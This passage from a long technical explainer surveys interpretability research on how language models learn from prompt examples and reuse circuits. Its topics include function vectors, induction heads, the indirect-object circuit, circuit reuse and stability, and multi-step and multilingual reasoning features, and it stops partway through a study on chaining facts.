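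One of their arguments is that, in a model the size of LLaMA-7B, the hand-built construction would need over 99.99% of the entries in the query and key matrices to be zero, and the real matrices contain far fewer zeros. This is fairly weak evidence, because von Oswald and colleagues had pointed out that only certain products of the matrices must match their construction. Much denser matrices can have the same products.

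A bigger problem for the gradient descent account is that shuffling the examples changes a language model's answers. A gradient step averages over all the examples, so their order shouldn't matter. Shen and colleagues found that LLaMA-7B was more sensitive to order than even the variants of gradient descent that process examples in sequence. This rules out an exact equivalence, but a network that runs gradient descent imprecisely could also be sensitive to order.

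Shen and colleagues also compared giving LLaMA-7B a few examples in the prompt with training it on the same examples by gradient descent. The model favoured different words under the two methods. Gradient descent was less accurate in most tests. On a news classification task, it reached 42% with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69%. They suggest that a model with examples in its prompt may recognize the task and draw on what it learned in pretraining.

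The mismatch in predicted words is weaker evidence than it seems, because models trained with different gradient descent settings usually had little overlap with one another too. Shen and colleagues also couldn't check every part of the network that might contain a small internal model.

Von Oswald and colleagues had already limited their findings to small transformers and simple regression, and expected gradient descent to explain only part of in-context learning. Shen and colleagues test the claim that in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent for every pretrained model and every task, and concede that this claim may be too strong. Fu and colleagues cite experiments on language tasks by Dai and colleagues that reached the opposite conclusion. So for language models the gradient descent account is still an open hypothesis, and a different kind of mechanism has better support.

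### A vector that triggers a task

If a model recognizes a known task, its activations should encode which task it is. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found such an encoding in GPT-J and several larger models.

They ran GPT-J on many few-shot prompts for one task and averaged each attention head's output at the last token. Next, they shuffled the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task, and inserted one head's average output:

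effect of a head = P(correct answer with the average inserted) − P(correct answer without it).

The researchers averaged this effect over many tasks and kept the top ten of GPT-J's 448 heads. The sum of these heads' average outputs for a task is its function vector. To test it, they added the vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the network. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, including opposites, capital cities and translation into French:

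| Model | Shuffled examples | With the vector | No examples | With the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures cover only questions that the model answers correctly with ten proper examples, so they measure what share of that ability the vector restores. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J almost never completed "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with the opposite of x, but it did so 68% of the time with the vector for opposites.

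Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, independently found a similar effect using the model's whole internal state instead of selected heads. Researchers often use "task vector" and "function vector" to mean much the same thing.

A function vector contains more than a list of likely answers. The vector for capital cities does promote words such as "Moscow" and "Bangkok". But when Todd and colleagues built a vector that promoted the same top 100 words as the vector for opposites, it scored 5%, compared with 48% for the original. Function vectors also lose most of their effect when added in late layers, which suggests that later parts of the network must still carry out the task.

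To some extent, the vectors can be combined. Given a list of countries, a model might copy the first, copy the last, or name the capital of the first. Todd and colleagues computed

copy the last + capital of the first − copy the first

and used the result as a vector for "capital of the last". It gave the right answer 60% of the time in GPT-J, better than the 32% that the model managed with ten examples of the combined task. The same arithmetic failed for opposites (7%) and French translation (6%), so the model doesn't generally store tasks as interchangeable parts.

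*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) finds that the vector the examples produce is close to a weighted sum of contributions from the individual examples, as *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) had conjectured. Examples that make clear which task is meant get more weight. In a prompt about plurals, for instance, "cat → cats" should count for more than "sheep → sheep", which could also be an example of copying. The evidence comes from simple word-mapping tasks.

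Function vectors combine a general mechanism with specific ones. The same few attention heads identify many different tasks, but translating a word and naming a country's capital still require different knowledge elsewhere in the network. This fits the idea that examples mainly help a model select an ability it already has, though a vector could also represent a task the model has just learned from the examples.

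### Function vector heads and induction heads

The heads that carry function vectors attend mostly to the answers in the examples, somewhat like induction heads. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested which of the two types few-shot learning depends on in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

In seven of twelve models, the 2% of attention heads that scored highest for induction included none of the 2% that scored highest for carrying function vectors. In the other five, the two groups overlapped by 5–15%. But the top heads in each group usually scored higher on the other measure than about 90–95% of all heads. Removing many induction heads in an ablation experiment therefore also removes some heads that carry function vectors.

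In an initial test, removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads. Yin and Steinhardt then repeated the test but spared the top function vector heads. In models with over a billion parameters, removing induction heads had about as little effect as removing random ones. Removing function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two types of head mattered about equally.

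This result conflicts less than it seems to with the evidence of Olsson and colleagues, because they studied how well a model uses a long text, which is a different ability from learning a task from ten examples. They measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in most of the models that Yin and Steinhardt tested, although the difference was smaller in larger models.

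The test is biased toward function vector heads, however, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them by their effect on few-shot tasks, but selected induction heads by where they attend in repeated random text. Function vector heads were therefore likely to matter more for few-shot tasks. Yin and Steinhardt did measure accuracy on separate tasks, though, so the function vector heads work beyond the tasks used to find them.

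In the Pythia models, induction heads formed around training step 1,000 of 143,000, while function vector heads emerged around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until training ended. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads formed and kept improving long afterward. Many function vector heads started out as induction heads, but no head changed in the other direction.

Yin and Steinhardt suspect that learning induction first helps models develop the more complex function vector mechanism. They did not test this by blocking induction heads during training to see whether function vector heads would still form, and some function vector heads never behaved like induction heads.

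### Few training tasks or many

Whether a network recalls known tasks or learns new ones depends partly on how many it trained on. Suppose a network has only ever met two regression tasks, y = x and y = 4x, with some random noise in the outputs. The best strategy is then to weigh the known tasks by how well they fit the examples. If the noise has a variance of 1 and both tasks are equally common, each gets a weight proportional to

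exp(−total squared error / 2).

For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the total squared error is 1 + 4 = 5 for y = x and 4 + 16 = 20 for y = 4x. The recall strategy therefore gives y = x about 1,800 times as much weight as y = 4x and predicts about 3 for x = 3, whereas least squares would give 6. Recall is the best possible strategy for prompts from the two known tasks, but it fails on y = 2x.

Raventós and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on different numbers of regression tasks while keeping the total number of prompts fixed. Transformers trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like the recall strategy and couldn't solve new tasks, while those trained on many more tasks could. In experiments with smaller transformers, the change came at about 2,900 tasks, and above that number training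 went much as it did with an unlimited supply of tasks.

The general solution isn't the best one for the training tasks. Even with thousands of tasks, perfect recall would give slightly better predictions on them. The transformers learned new tasks only because they fell short of perfect recall. Garg and colleagues got similar results with different networks and tasks, with partial success after training on 1,000 functions and nearly full success after 10,000.

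Other experiments use Markov chains, random sequences in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. Each chain has its own probabilities and counts as one task. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) explains a transformer's behaviour on these tasks as a competition between four strategies. Two retrieve a chain learned in training, and two estimate the probabilities from the prompt. In each pair, one strategy uses only how often each symbol occurs, and the other uses how often each symbol follows another.

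*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) examines the circuits behind such strategies. In the circuit that recalls known chains, the first layer passes on the previous symbol, as it would for an induction head. The second layer then averages over the sequence instead of searching for matching symbols. This produces a task vector, which represents how likely each known chain is. A network that has memorized its tasks can therefore produce task vectors, so finding one in a language model is not evidence of a general learning algorithm.

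Recalling a known task and learning a new one may also produce different internal states in a network. According to *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026), when the examples could fit several known tasks, the network's state is a weighted average of those tasks' vectors. To learn a new task, the network may have to move to a state that no combination of the known vectors can produce. If this holds in language models, researchers could use it to tell when a model is doing more than recalling a known task.

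### When in-context learning fades

In grokking, a network memorizes first and generalizes later. The reverse can happen in some small transformers, where in-context learning appears early and then disappears as training continues, even though the network still gets its training examples right.

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) studies this with prompts that contain a few labelled images and another image for the network to label. One strategy finds the image of the same class in the prompt and copies its label, which works for classes the network has never seen. The strategy that eventually replaces it stores the right label for each class in the network's weights, but uses the prompt to confirm that the label is among the options. This second strategy fails when the prompt assigns new labels.

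The two strategies compete, but they also share parts of the network, and the slow growth of the stored-label strategy helps the copying strategy form. Copying then develops faster and dominates for a while, until the stored-label strategy replaces it because stored labels work slightly better in the long run.

Their advantage disappeared when the image to be labelled was identical to one in the prompt rather than a different example of the same class, presumably because identical images are easier to match. In-context learning then persisted. A network can therefore learn a general mechanism and still end up relying on a more specialized one, if the specialized one fits the training data better.

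The pretrained language models discussed here show little sign of losing their ability to learn from examples in the prompt as training continues. Few-shot accuracy in the Pythia models rose gradually throughout training. Shen and colleagues found that GPT-J's ability to classify news from examples hardly changed over the part of training they examined, although its weights kept changing. Ordinary text may contain too many tasks for recall to replace learning from the prompt. But few-shot tests on familiar tasks can't show whether recall has replaced it, because a model could pass them either by recalling the task or by learning it from the examples.

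## Circuit parts shared between different tasks

An induction head is useful in almost any text that repeats itself, but it does only one small job. A larger circuit, with several kinds of attention heads working together, would be better evidence for general mechanisms if a model used it for tasks that look unrelated. The best-studied candidate is a circuit that chooses between two names.

### How GPT-2 chooses between two names

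The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". The model has to choose between two earlier names, and the wrong one, "John", appears more often. Mary is the indirect object, so researchers call this task indirect object identification. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied it in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences. The right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, which corresponds to about 35 times the probability (e^3.56 ≈ 35).

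The circuit works in three steps:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name is a repeat, and where it appeared before.
2. At the last word, "to", inhibition heads read this record and change the queries of later heads, so that those heads pay less attention to "John".
3. Name-mover heads, also at "to", attend to earlier names and copy what they find. With "John" suppressed, they attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its logit.

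Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching. This method lets a change to one head reach only chosen components, whereas in ordinary activation patching the change can spread through every later part of the model. They first identified the heads that affect the logits directly, then the earlier heads that affect the queries of those heads, and so on.

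The full circuit has 26 heads of seven kinds. Some are induction heads, which play an unusual role here by attending from the second "John" to the word after the first "John" and giving later heads another sign that the name is a repeat. Backup name movers copy the right name only after researchers ablate the regular ones, so ablating a single head can make it seem less important than it is. Negative name movers lower the logit of the right name, perhaps to limit the loss when the model is wrong.

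None of the steps depends on which names the sentence contains, so the circuit is a general algorithm across names, though only for a narrow kind of sentence. The account is incomplete, since the circuit failed the hardest of the researchers' tests and leaves out the MLPs. Removing any single MLP after the first had little effect on performance, but removing all of them left the model unable to do the task.

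### The same heads in a question about colours

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) looked for this circuit in a task with no names. They first confirmed that the name circuit exists in the larger GPT2-Medium. The new prompts described three objects on a table, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asked for the colour of one. Each prompt began with a solved example to show the model that the answer should be a colour.

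| Step | Names | Colours |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a repeat | "John" appears twice | "pencil" appears twice |
| Guide the mover heads | Inhibition heads steer them away from "John" | Content-gatherer heads tell them the question is about the pencil |
| Copy the answer | Mover heads copy "Mary" | Mover heads copy "blue" |

Of the 32 heads in the two circuits combined, 25 (78%) were in both. Most of the other seven guide the movers. Three inhibition heads and a negative mover were only in the names circuit, and three content gatherers were only in the colours circuit. When the researchers stopped the content gatherers from reading the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about what the model would get by picking one of the three colours at random. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads from the same layers had no effect.

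Merullo and colleagues chose the colour task after noticing that it seemed to need a similar strategy, so the 78% figure doesn't estimate how much two tasks typically share. They also examined two tasks that seemed less similar. In one, the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Three of the 18 components in that circuit also belonged to the name circuit, and four belonged to the colour circuit. In the other, the model names a country's capital. Four of the 16 components in that circuit were in both the name and colour circuits, and all four were mover heads. The model apparently uses some of the same heads to copy an answer from the text and to get a capital city from the word "France", but it prepares the answer in different ways.

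### Repairing the colour task

GPT2-Medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly, although it always chose one of the three colours on the table. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one. If these heads work the same way in both tasks, making them attend only to the wrong colours should make the mover heads ignore those colours.

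Merullo and colleagues therefore forced the inhibition heads and the negative mover to divide their attention between the two wrong colours:

| Heads redirected | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The gain in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks. The negative mover lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, and the researchers used the right answer to identify the wrong colours and make it attend to them, so accuracy was bound to improve.

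The effect on the mover heads, which the researchers had not changed directly, is more informative. After the researchers redirected the inhibition heads, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours (8.7% less on average) and slightly more to the right one. Their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. These changes are what we would expect from the name circuit, so inhibition seems to affect copying in the same way for names and colours.

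Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model can't use its inhibition heads here because of their position. The content gatherers, which collect information about the subject of the question, are in layers 11 to 13, and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, so the information may arrive too late for the inhibition heads to use. A deeper model could have more inhibition heads in later layers.

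Reuse may also be harder to see in larger models. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the output in each task. In GPT2-Large, five of the ten were the same for the name and colour tasks. In GPT2-XL, none were the same, but several of the heads that mattered for names also acted as movers on the colour task. A large model may have many heads that can do the same job and use different ones in different tasks, so two tasks could share an algorithm even if their most important heads differ.

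### Measuring reuse and specificity

Merullo and colleagues compared tasks one pair at a time. Li and Subramani compared six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, easy science exam questions and hard ones. They used five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, each with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

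For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they scored every part of the model and kept the top 10% as the circuit for that example. The task's circuit consists of the parts that appear in at least half of the example circuits. They then measured consistency by

reuse = average over the examples of (parts in both the example's circuit and the task's circuit) / (parts in the example's circuit).

An example's circuit in Llama 3.2 3B has a total of 70 attention heads and MLP blocks. If 63 of these are also in the task's circuit, reuse for that example is 90%. High reuse means the model relies on much the same parts for every input.

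Their other measure tests whether a circuit matters more for its own task than other circuits do:

specificity gap = (accuracy lost on a task without its own circuit) − (average accuracy lost on that task without another task's circuit).

For example, if performance on addition drops 60 percentage points when the addition circuit is removed, and an average of 58 when one of the other five circuits is removed instead, the gap is 2 points.

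Li and Subramani scored the parts with two gradient-based methods. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several steps between two prompts. Relevance patching (RelP) changes the rules for computing the gradient, to bring the estimate closer to the result of real patching. The table also gives the circuits' average necessity, which is near 0 when removing a circuit does no more harm than removing random parts:

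| Parts and method | Median reuse | Specificity gap | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points | 0.56 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points | 0.11 |
| MLP neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points | 0.49 |
| MLP neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points | 0.50 |

At the level of attention heads and blocks, a model uses nearly the same parts for every example of a task, but removing another task's circuit harms performance almost as much as removing the task's own circuit. Circuits made of individual neurons matter mainly for their own task, but the important neurons change from one example to the next. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros gave the same contrast.

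Both a bag of heuristics and a general algorithm can produce low reuse of neurons. Each heuristic covers only some inputs, and a general algorithm has to work on different content each time. Li and Subramani repeated the analysis in Gemma 2 2B with features, units that a separately trained network extracts from the residual stream. When they removed the 256 features that recurred across the name sentences, the model still got every sentence right. Removing the most important features for each individual sentence made the right name far less likely. They concluded that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ from sentence to sentence. This is consistent with a general algorithm, because even a circuit that can copy any name needs different features to represent "Mary" and "John".

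Features had an average reuse of 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons in the same model. Most of the difference came from addition, where reuse was 4% for neurons and 41% for features, so using features did not generally solve the problem of low reuse. The features that recur across sums may be closer to the units the model uses to add, but the evidence comes from only one model.

For circuits of heads and blocks, changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap (parts in both divided by parts in either) of 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The RelP circuits of heads and blocks also had little necessity, so their small specificity gap is not strong evidence that the tasks share important machinery.

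### Shared algorithms and shared plumbing

Several earlier studies took shared parts as evidence of a shared algorithm. Li and Subramani cite Lan and colleagues, who found a common sub-circuit in related tasks that involve continuing a sequence, and Mondorf and colleagues, who found overlapping circuits for similar edits to a string of text. But two tasks can depend on the same part simply because every task needs it. A chess program and a word processor both stop working if you remove the computer's power supply, though they share no algorithm for playing chess or editing text.

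In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 parts, 14 of which were MLP blocks. These blocks plausibly do work that almost any later computation needs, such as recalling facts or turning tokens into a more useful form.

Much of the overlap in the Gemma models arises because the circuits consist mostly of MLP blocks, and the models have few of these. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks. The EAP-IG circuit for one example has 24 parts, and on average about 22 of them are MLP blocks. Any two sets of 22 blocks drawn from 26 share at least 18, whatever the tasks are.

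The three shared attention heads in Llama are more varied. One directs 76% of its attention to the marker at the beginning of the text, which usually means that a head is idle. Another ranks above 99.9% of the model's heads in how much it attends to the body of the prompt. It puts 34% of its attention on the digits in addition problems and 47% on the names in name sentences. It could be a general mechanism for fetching whatever the task is about, but the only evidence is its attention on 16 prompts per task, and the researchers did not test what information it carries.

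Testing an unrelated task helps to rule out general-purpose parts that the model uses for many kinds of task. If a part matters for names and colours but not for comparing years, it is more likely to belong to a method that the first two tasks share. The name and colour circuits do fairly well on this test, while the large shared blocks in Li and Subramani's study do badly.

But a general mechanism would also have a small specificity gap, because removing it would hurt every task. Li and Subramani acknowledge this and suggest that models may develop reusable operations, such as retrieving information from the text, and that this reuse may help them generalize. A small specificity gap therefore doesn't show whether the shared parts do general reasoning or just basic processing that many tasks need.

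To tell whether a shared part does the same job in both tasks or only provides general support, researchers have to change what it computes instead of removing it. They first work out its role in one task, then predict how a particular change to its activation will alter the answer in the other. If the part only provides general support, the change should cause general damage or have no effect, rather than produce the predicted answer. Redirecting the inhibition heads and swapping between sums and dates in Llama-3.1-8B were both tests of this kind. Nobody has done this for the 14 shared MLP blocks, so their role is still unknown.

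Addition was the clearest exception to the general overlap. Li and Subramani paired it with each of the other tasks and removed only the heads and blocks that were in the addition circuit but not in the other task's circuit. Addition lost 95% of its accuracy, while the other tasks lost an average of 25%. Some whole heads and blocks in these models are therefore fairly specialized for arithmetic, though the models could still use them for many kinds of addition.

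### More training and other models

A mechanism that keeps changing during training would be a poor basis for predictions about later models. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked the circuits for the name task and three others over 300 billion tokens of training, in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

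Models of different sizes learned each task after a similar amount of training. Name-mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, just before or while a model learned to choose the right name. Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn sooner, and on the name task, models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned more slowly than those with 410 million to 2.8 billion. Tigges and colleagues suggest that the speed at which the necessary heads form may limit how soon a model can learn a task.

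Individual heads later lost their roles to other heads, but the algorithm stayed broadly the same. Other researchers found much the same turnover among induction heads. The algorithm was also similar in small and large models, though the larger ones used more components. Some details differed from GPT-2. In Pythia, heads that suppress repeated words help by lowering the logit of the wrong name, whereas similar heads in GPT-2 small lower the logit of the right one.

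Fine-tuning, or further training on narrower data, also seems to preserve circuits. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) examined how models keep track of the things a text mentions, such as which object is in which box. Models fine-tuned on mathematics do this much better than the original model, but they use mostly the same circuit, which tracks the position of the right item in the text. With only this circuit active, the fine-tuned models did better than the whole original model. The study attributes the gain mainly to better use of the position information.

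Li and Subramani measured reuse in OLMo-2-1B, which trained on about 4 trillion tokens. They counted only parts found in at least 95% of a task's example circuits. By this strict measure, reuse was 44–67% within the first 32 billion tokens, but only 7–19% for addition and 19–26% for names during most of the later training. One might expect reuse to rise if a model gradually replaced narrow rules with one general mechanism. The early values are hard to interpret, though, because the model was still close to guessing on most tasks.

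The name circuit in OLMo remained important through the main part of training, with a necessity of 50–70%. This fell to 9–13% in a short final stage on specially selected data. The model may have developed other ways to do the task, or the circuit search may have worked less well on the final model. Either way, it is risky to assume that a circuit found at one stage of training will still matter at the end.

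Differences between model families can be even larger. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) studied how models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters compare two numbers. The Qwen models all relied on a few attention heads that write the relevant information to the residual stream. In other families, this information appeared much earlier and was spread over many components. Models can therefore do the same simple task with quite different circuits, so finding an algorithm in one family doesn't show that training generally leads to it.

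### Steady circuits and generalization

If a model uses one method for a whole class of problems, its circuit should stay much the same from one kind of problem to another. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, turned this idea into a measure. Instead of deciding which connections belong to a circuit, Sun gave every connection e in the model a score for each kind of problem:

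importance of e = average over the problems of (performance measure without e − performance measure of the intact model).

The researcher then ranks all the connections by importance for each of two problem types and correlates the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical. A model's circuit is stable on a task if the average correlation across pairs of problem types is high.

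Sun applied the measure to addition in Gemma 2 2B, which has more than 79,000 such connections. The two numbers had one to eight digits each, giving 64 combinations of lengths. Grouping combinations whose circuits had a correlation of at least 0.6 produced about five families. For example, sums of equally long numbers formed one family, and sums with a much longer first number formed another. With a threshold of 0.4, all 64 combinations formed a single group, so whether the model has one addition circuit or several depends partly on the chosen threshold.

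The families matched differences in accuracy. The model tended to do better when the longer number came first, and swapping the two numbers could change its accuracy by more than 20%. A model that fully used the fact that a + b = b + a would not be expected to show this difference. Circuits also differed between similar tasks, such as adding a one-digit number to an eight-digit number and adding a two-digit number to an eight-digit number.

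This suggests that Gemma lacks a single procedure for addition, but it doesn't show that the changing circuit causes the errors. Numbers of different lengths may require different attention heads to line up the digits, even if the same components then add them. Sun also found a link between stable circuits and generalization on Boolean expressions and sports questions. Prompting a model to write out its reasoning could make its circuits more stable.

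de Varda and colleagues give related evidence from sums written in numerals and in words. Across their 13 models, the overlap between a model's circuits for numerals and for English words had a correlation of 0.75 with its accuracy on the English sums. For Spanish the correlation was 0.58, and for Italian it was 0.47, which is not statistically significant with so few models.

De Varda and colleagues also tested how well the use of the numeral circuit predicts which individual sums Llama-3.1-8B gets right. In English, circuit use explained 11.0% of the variation, about as much as the model's uncertainty over its next token (11.9%). In Spanish, uncertainty was a much better predictor, explaining 20.4% against 5.3% for circuit use. Both predictors can be computed without knowing the correct answers. But the researchers stress that knowing which neurons two formats share does not tell them what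 algorithm those neurons run.

### Reuse from one kind of prompt to another

Followed literally, the three steps of the name circuit would give no answer for a sentence that repeated both names. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, describe a study by Nainani and colleagues that tested the circuit on variants of the original prompts. The model reused the circuit but added input connections, so the circuit found on one template was only part of the mechanism. Li and colleagues conclude from this study and the one on the colour task that "neither reuse nor failure should be presumed" in a new setting.

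Their experiments support both halves of the warning. They gave Pythia-410M long strings of the symbols B and C and measured how its preference between two answer words changed with the number of Bs. Neither word was correct, so the task had no meaning beyond the symbols. Depending on the order of the symbols, ablating one to 12 attention heads removed 65.5–91.6% of this effect.

They then tested heads chosen in this way on ordinary language. They gave the model sixteen reports that something was in one of two states, such as open or closed, and asked whether more of them supported one state than the other. The model got 77.2% of the answers right. Ablating eight heads chosen only on symbols, with "yes" and "no" as the answer words, lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for eight random heads and 15.2 points for eight heads chosen on the language task itself.

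Changing only the answer words could weaken the reuse considerably. Heads chosen with the answer words "various" and "successful" accounted for 77% of the effect when the words were "yes" and "no", but only 38% when they were "cat" and "dog". In a wider test of 1,024 combinations of answer words and symbol orders, a fixed set of heads met the researchers' standard for strong reuse in only 6%. The transfer from symbols to language is also ambiguous, because both tasks used "yes" and "no" as answers. The shared heads may weigh evidence in both tasks, or they may only help turn a finished judgement into one of those words.

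## Multi-step and abstract reasoning inside the model

Most of the mechanisms that language models share between tasks do one small job, such as copying a name or adding two numbers. Reasoning also requires using the result of one step as the input to the next. A model with general machinery for chaining steps could combine facts or apply rules in ways that its training text never showed. Otherwise, it would have to memorize each combination or rely on loose associations that happen to give the right answer.

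### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. It could also have learned a direct association, since many texts presumably mention both cities.

Lindsey and colleagues traced the features a model uses to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found two routes to the answer. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly.

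To test the two-step route, the researchers suppressed the Dallas features. The Texas features weakened, and the model named the capital of a different state. They then replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the answer changed to Sacramento. The prompt still contained the word "Dallas", so a model that used only the shortcut would have kept answering Austin. But the swap doesn't measure how much each route normally contributes, because the researchers chose the strength of the intervention, and they sometimes needed a stronger one to replace Texas with a place that was not a US state.

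*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), an Anthropic study, repeated this kind of test on more prompts and newer models. For each word in the vocabulary, the researchers computed a direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to produce that word, immediately or later in the text. They averaged across a thousand prompts so that each direction would represent the concept in general rather than its use in one sentence.

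When the model processes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" is active in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the residual stream and left everything else unchanged. For example, a vector with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" would then have 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant". The swap changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

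On 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the predicted answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly. If the direction for "spider" already contained some of the answer "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth. The difference suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then uses it to find the number.

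A failed swap does not necessarily mean that the model took a shortcut, because the method only has directions for concepts that fit into one token, and some swaps may be too weak to override the original concept.

### One concept for many questions

A middle step would be more useful if any later computation could read it. The workspace study tested this with questions about France's capital, language and continent. For each question, the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the same way, and the model gave the answer for China each time.

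Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It was most reliable for countries and did poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or it may represent them along directions that don't match the number words.

The same study also found tasks for which the model does not use these directions. When the researchers swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one while Sonnet 4.5 worked on a Spanish passage, the model said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text.

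The model therefore has more than one way to use the fact that a text is in Spanish. Routine tasks, such as continuing the text, have their own pathways, while less predictable questions depend on a representation that many later computations can use. This split between narrow and general mechanisms is plausible, but the evidence for this contrast comes from only eight passages.

### The same circuit in several languages

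Translated prompts also test for shared machinery, because they can have the same meaning and no words in common. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They identified 27 features as the multilingual part of the circuits, and 20 of these were active in all three languages. Features for smallness and for opposites activate features for largeness, while other features track the language and select the right word.

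The researchers could edit each part separately. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the original prompt. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" made the model give the opposite of "hot", again in the right language. Replacing the language features changed only the language of the answer. The synonym edit took effect only at about four times the features' normal strength, but this threshold was similar in all three languages.

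Sharing is also incomplete. Only 10 of the 27 features influenced the answer enough to appear in the simplified circuit diagrams for all three prompts. English seems to be the default, since the features for largeness often promote English words more directly than French or Chinese ones. The workspace study also found signs of this in a newer model. When the prompt asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the directions for the English words "big" and "bigger" were active in the middle layers. Replacing them with the directions for "long" and "longer" changed the answer from the Chinese word for "big" to the one for "long".

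To see how much Haiku shares features across languages beyond the example of opposites, Lindsey and colleagues ran it on paragraphs about many topics and their translations, and measured the overlap in active features. The overlap was highest in the middle layers, while the first and last layers were more specific to each language. Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model. The difference between the models was especially large for language pairs with different scripts, such as English and Chinese.

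Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar pattern across successive generations of models. The proportion of neurons shared between languages rises, and switching these neurons off does disproportionately more damage than switching off neurons specific to one language.

Models that share meanings across languages can still be less capable in some languages than in others. They often failed on sums written in Spanish or Italian words although they could do the same sums in numerals. In *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, Shomali, Victor and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that matter for school maths problems but not for general language tasks, comparing English, German, French and Hindi in three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The sets of weights for each language overlapped only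 partly, again mostly in the middle layers. English had the most of these weights and Hindi the fewest. The models were also most accurate in English and least accurate in Hindi, and the smallest model solved 34% of the problems in English and 14.5% in Hindi.

These weights seem to help more with calculation than with planning a solution. In one problem, the smallest model chose the right steps but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 734. With its maths weights strengthened by 10%, it wrote the same steps and got the correct answer, 694. Most of the other improvements also came from corrected arithmetic. Overlap between languages on maths problems is therefore not evidence that the models use a general method for deciding what to do next.

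### Learning to chain facts

Nobody outside the developer can check whether a commercial model's training text already combined two facts. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, avoided this problem by training an eight-layer transformer from random weights on invented facts of the same form as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". They also trained it on some of the combinations that follow from such facts, such as "Barack's wife was born in 1964". The model had to answer without writing down the middle step.

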